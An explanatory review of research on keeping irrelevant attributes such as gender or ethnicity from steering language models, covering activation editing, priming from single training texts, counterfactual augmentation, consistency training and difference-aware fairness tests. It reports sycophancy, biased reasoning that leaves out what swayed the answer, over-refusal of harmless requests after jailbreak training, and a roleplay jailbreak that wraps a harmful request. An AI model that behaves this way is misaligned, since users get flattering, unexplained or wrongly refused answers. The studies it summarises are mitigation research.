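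where λ sets how much the removal of the attribute counts. Because the second network receives the attribute separately, the code can omit it and still keep everything else.

Simai and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using activations from the older model BERT. After gender information was removed, a classifier identified the person's gender about 56% of the time, which they describe as roughly chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for the best earlier method at a similar level of removal. The test measures what classifiers can recover, not whether a model makes fairer decisions, so the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured are more relevant to hiring.

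An edit can also affect associations that nobody meant to change. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each time targeting stereotypes about race, gender, religion or profession. For each context, the model compared a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. The overall score combines coherence and balance:

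score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Here C is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a related continuation above the unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If an edit lowers S to 55 but also lowers C to 80, the score is still 80 × 45 / 50 = 72, because the loss of coherence offsets the reduction in stereotyping.

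The techniques significantly improved the score for the targeted kind of stereotype in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened the scores for other kinds in 31.5% of checks. Removing a direction at one layer reduced the preference for the targeted stereotypes in 35% of the runs, and removing it at the last five layers did so in 42.5%. An instruction to avoid stereotypes succeeded in 45%, though seven of the ten models appear to be base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

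These results are much worse than those of Karvonen and Marks, but the method was cruder. Chand and colleagues derived their directions from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", edited only a few layers, and removed the direction entirely instead of moving activations to a midpoint. They also had only 78 examples about religion, so some of the apparent side effects there may be noise. Their results are a good reason to check other attributes after an edit, though other methods may not do the same damage.

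Better methods can't avoid every side effect, because some attributes overlap with relevant information. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that the attribute is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. In the Singapore résumés, the languages were almost enough to identify a candidate's ethnicity, so no edit could remove all information about ethnicity and keep all information about the languages. For a job that requires Tamil, the employer would have to let the model use some information that also reveals ethnicity.

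## Training models to keep associations apart

Editing a model's activations does not change its parameters, so the program has to repeat the edit at every use. Further training changes the parameters permanently, so it could in principle make instructions, redactions and edits unnecessary. But the associations also come from training, and a few exposures to one text can create a new association.

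### One text about vermilion

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) followed this process one text at a time in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Some state facts, such as that most American states require teachers to have a degree. Others are fantasies or falsehoods, and the strangest are shuffled words. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also applied "vermilion" to sand, human skin and polluted water, which it called "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

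Sun and colleagues trained models on batches of eight texts. They put the new text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches and filled the other seven places in each with Wikipedia articles or with instructions and answers. They repeated the experiment separately for each of the 1,320 texts.

To measure how far a keyword had spread, they used openings on the same theme that had nothing to do with the text, such as "The color of polluted water is". The priming score is

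S = average of P(keyword | opening) after training / P(keyword | opening) before training

In an invented example, training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00002 to 0.003 in the opening about sand, and from 0.00001 to 0.0005 in the one about polluted water. The ratios are 150 and 50, so the score is their average, 100. A score of 1 means no change on average. A memorisation score uses the same ratio for the original text, to check that the model has learned it.

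The score is relative, and in this example "vermilion" still has a probability of only 0.3% for sand. But the keyword also appeared more often when Sun and colleagues let a model write freely.

Sun and colleagues could predict before training whether a keyword would spread to other contexts. It spread if the model gave it a probability below about 0.001 in the new text, and spread very little above that threshold. This held for PaLM 2 (a Google model from 2023), Gemma and Llama. The keyword's rarity can't explain the result, because each keyword appears in 110 texts and the pattern held within each of these groups. All 110 share the same openings, so the keyword's probability after those openings is the same for all of them before training.

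One possible reason is that a surprising text requires a bigger change to the model. To memorise it, the model may have to raise the keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1, which lowers the loss on that word by about 11.5. If the probability starts at 0.1, the loss falls by only 2.3. In PaLM 2, priming grew together with memorisation over the first five training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it did not. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

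Three exposures to a text were enough for the pattern to appear, even when they were 20 batches apart. The effect spread mostly to openings on the same theme. A text about vermilion had much less effect on openings about countries or jobs, as if the model had learned that "vermilion" is an answer to questions about colour rather than that joy is vermilion.

Here a rare and surprising statement displaces common knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of overshadowing, where a common statement displaces a rare one. However, the models were small, and the text filled an eighth of each of 20 consecutive batches, giving it far more weight than it would have in an ordinary training run. The result probably matters most to companies that update a finished model with a few new documents.

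### Easier sentences and discarded changes

If a low keyword probability causes the spread, raising that probability should reduce it. Sun and colleagues tested this with "stepping-stone" rewriting, in which Gemini adds related words before the keyword. One text originally included the claim that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, then adds that it is "more accurately described as vermilion". The word "red-orange" makes "vermilion" much less surprising.

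The other remedy leaves the text alone and, after 20 training steps, undoes the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues found this by accident. Researchers who prune changes normally keep the largest ones, but keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the learning and the spread. When Sun and colleagues kept the next 15% instead, the spread fell. They then tried keeping all but the largest changes.

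| Median reduction in the priming score | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Undoing the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Neither remedy stopped the models from learning the new text. Undoing the largest changes also did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. Nobody knows why undoing these changes works. Undoing just the largest 4% of changes had only a mild effect.

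The percentages are reductions in a ratio, so they make the remaining effect seem smaller than it is. If the score was 100, a 50% reduction still leaves "vermilion" 50 times as probable as before training, and a 96% reduction leaves it 4 times as probable.

Sun and colleagues tried the rewriting only on the 48 texts that had caused the most spread. Some of these must have owed their high scores partly to luck, and would have scored lower on a second try anyway. But ordinary rewrites of the same texts helped less, so luck is not the main explanation. A more serious problem is that the score measures only the keyword. The rewritten text may have moved the surprise to "red-orange", and the model may now describe sand as red-orange without affecting the score. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the score to related words, which would show whether this happens.

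### Swapping the attribute in the training text

A stereotype usually comes from many texts, none of them surprising, so these remedies do not work on it. Counterfactual data augmentation instead rebalances the training text. The developer adds a gender-swapped copy of a sentence, such as "He is a nurse" for "She is a nurse", and trains the model on both.

Suppose that a collection has 1,000 sentences with "she" and 1,000 with "he", and that 90 of the "she" sentences and 10 of the "he" sentences mention a nurse. A model that learns these frequencies gives "nurse" a probability of 9% in sentences with "she" and 1% in sentences with "he". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 2,000 sentences of each kind, and 100 of each kind mention a nurse, so both probabilities become 5%.

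*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early paper on the method, applies it to text prediction and to coreference, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. In coreference, a properly swapped sentence keeps the same correct answer, so nobody has to label the copies by hand.

Swapping gendered words from a list can produce ungrammatical sentences. The word list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "father" with "mother", but also "hosts" with "hostesses". A program that replaces every listed word would turn "the museum hosts a concert" into "the museum hostesses a concert". Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, identify this as a weakness of word lists, along with their failure to generalise to unlisted words. They trained a model to write the swapped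 sentences instead, which reduced both problems.

Even with a better generator, someone has to decide which sentences to leave alone, and that means deciding where gender is relevant. The method treats every link between gender and another word as a mistake, so "She is pregnant" would get the copy "He is pregnant", and a true biography of a woman would get a false one about a man. The developer also has to know about the attribute in advance. A list of gendered words does nothing about dialect, which affected Törnberg's ratings much more than names did.

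### Rewarding the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training starts from the model's answers instead of its training text. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question that contains no cue, often with written reasoning.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a user who thinks the answer is B.
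3. They fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the question with the cue.

The suggested option is random, so it is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests, much as GPT-4.1 sided against users when Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic.

Nobody needs to know the right answers, because the target is the model's own answer. For the same reason, the method can't correct a mistake the model makes without the cue, and it may make that mistake more stable.

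To measure the influence of a cue that points to a wrong option, Chua and colleagues calculated

biased reasoning rate = share choosing that option with the cue − share choosing it without the cue

For user suggestions, the rate fell by 86%, from 23 to 3 percentage points, on question types that were not in the training data.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that trains the activations. They took four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash and minimised

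loss = average of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

where h is the activation vector for one token at one layer and h₀ comes from the model before this training. If a two-number activation is (3, 1) with the cue and (1, 1) without it, the squared distance is 4. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Copying the activations from a question without the user's wrong suggestion into a run with it made a small Gemma model resist the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. This suggested that training on activations would work well, but the training was less effective than the copying. It reduced sycophancy about as much as training on answers did, and neither kind of training did much harm to the models' general knowledge.

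The two versions seem to work differently inside the model. In one Gemma model, training on answers made its answers with and without the cue more alike but pushed the corresponding activations further apart. So a model that gives the same answer both ways may still represent the cue internally, and the remaining difference in activations could affect its answers in situations that the training did not cover. Affine concept editing, by contrast, removes a difference from the activations directly.

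### Whether one cue protects against others

A developer can't train against every irrelevant detail, so the method is much more useful if its effect carries over. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 only on suggestions by the user and then tested eight other cues. A control model had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without any cues. These are some of the biased reasoning rates, in percentage points:

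| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| user suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| an example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| black square beside the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| order of the two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |

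(For "Are you sure?" and the order of texts, the figure is how often the model changed its answer.)

Over all eight untrained cues, the average fell from 43 to 27, a reduction of 37%. The control fell to 38 without training on any cue, so it is fairer to credit consistency training with only the reduction from 38 to 27, about 29%. This benefit did not require anyone to anticipate the cues.

Of these, the irrelevant fact is the closest to leakage. The prompt includes a fact about an option, such as that it begins with L, the 12th letter of the alphabet, along with a warning that this may be irrelevant. Training on users' suggestions more than halved the fact's influence.

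Training hardly reduced the influence of the order of the texts. Chua and colleagues think this is because the prompt contains no words for the model to learn to ignore. Variety in the training also mattered. The average reduction was only 20% when they used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases.

It isn't clear how far this would apply to the influences in the earlier sections. Most of the cues in the table push the model toward a particular option, whereas a name on a résumé or a liking for koalas doesn't suggest an answer. The two studies of consistency training tested neither kind of prompt. A direct test would be easy to set up. A researcher could ask a model for Michael's favourite food with and without the mention of Henry's liking for koalas, train it to give the answer from the koala-free prompt in both cases, and then measure leakage from concepts that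 were not in the training. The test would be especially worth running on instruction-tuned models, since they mostly leaked more than their base versions in the original tests.

Such training would also need a good target. If the attribute is a weak but legitimate clue, as liking yellow is in the bus driver example, the answer given without it is a slightly wrong target. The error is tiny in that example, but it would be larger for attributes that are stronger clues.

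### Ignoring too much

Irpan and colleagues ran into this cost when they trained models against jailbreaks. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text that makes a model comply, for instance by asking it to play a cocky expert who never turns down a challenge. The wrapping is an irrelevant cue, because the request is as harmful with it as without it. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two tests:

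| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| on activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| on answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| on both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests looked harmful, so the rates would be higher in ordinary use. Still, the version that stopped the most attacks also refused the most harmless requests. This is to be expected, since every training example was a request the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. They also warn that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much information in general, which their tests could have missed.

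Training a model to ignore attributes such as race or gender can reverse a bias instead of removing it, which may be why newer models rate minority names as more hireable. It could also leave a model unable to recognise differences that should count. In the United States, for example, a compulsory military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives a man and a woman the same answer about their legal position is wrong about one of them.

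In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of whether models recognize differences between groups when those differences matter. As examples of failure, they cite a Claude model that said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and a Gemini model that recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

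Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions but not in the other half. One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks which item the store might refuse to allow at a job interview. The right answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

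Two scores summarise the results. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and N the number on which it should. Let W be the number of times it picks out a group when it should treat both alike. Then

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind, with A = 600 and W = 200. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800 = 0.75. An instruction to avoid bias then makes it more cautious, so A falls to 400 and W to 50. Contextual awareness rises to 400 / 450 ≈ 0.89, but difference awareness drops to 0.40. Someone who looked only for unjustified distinctions would see an improvement, although the model now misses 200 more justified ones.

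Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and a Gemma 2 model scored 0.95 or above on two standard fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Four instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly stated that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it when told to be fair. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to find differences where none should count.

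This is good evidence that instructions to be fair can suppress correct answers. It is weaker evidence about training, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after training it to avoid bias. They suspect that difference awareness depends on how developers fine-tune their models, which is plausible because this awareness doesn't rise with capability.

Four of the eight sets ask about facts, such as American law or the make-up of a workforce. The other four ask about values, such as whether certain groups should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Answers to the value questions are less settled, and a model that "fails" them may simply reflect a different moral view. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against averaging the sets.

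The models may also have the knowledge but fail to use it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that a model defaults to equal treatment when it has to find a relevant difference and work out what follows from it in a single step. Having the model first identify the relevant differences and then decide gave significantly better results across four benchmarks and ten models, some with trillions of parameters. If this explanation is right, the failure resembles a semantic illusion, where a model has a fact but fails to use it when the question is worded a certain way.

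The obvious remedy is to train on both pairs of prompts whose difference should not affect the answer and pairs whose difference should. A model could learn to give the same loan decision to a man and a woman with the same finances, but different answers when they ask about the military draft. Consistency training gets its targets without extra labeling, but for pairs of the second kind, someone would have to decide in each case whether the difference should count.

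### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI publishes its aims in a document called the Model Spec and released a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this version as a set of five values meant to guide models in situations their instructions don't cover. A new part, "consider context carefully", describes what a model should do with earlier conversations, stored memories and similar evidence about the user.

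The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to leakage is that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, the model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against risks such as misreading it. It should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In one example, a user once mentioned being pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it later drafts to the user's colleagues.

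That example has an easy answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the same of many of the new examples, and thinks they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The salary advice in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues is a difficult case. A conversation about budget travel might be a sign that the user needs money soon, or it might mean nothing, and a rule to weigh benefits against risks leaves the model to judge which.

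Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the new Model Spec has made the two approaches more different.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". One of its aims, KIberblick reports, is that models should fully and accurately answer questions about how they used context. This looks especially hard to achieve because a model that leaves an influence out of its written reasoning may also fail to describe it correctly when a user asks.

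PersistBench is already a suitable test of the rule about unnecessary context. To see whether the rule makes a difference, OpenAI could run the test's questions, including those that require a stored fact, on the same model before and after training it on the new version.
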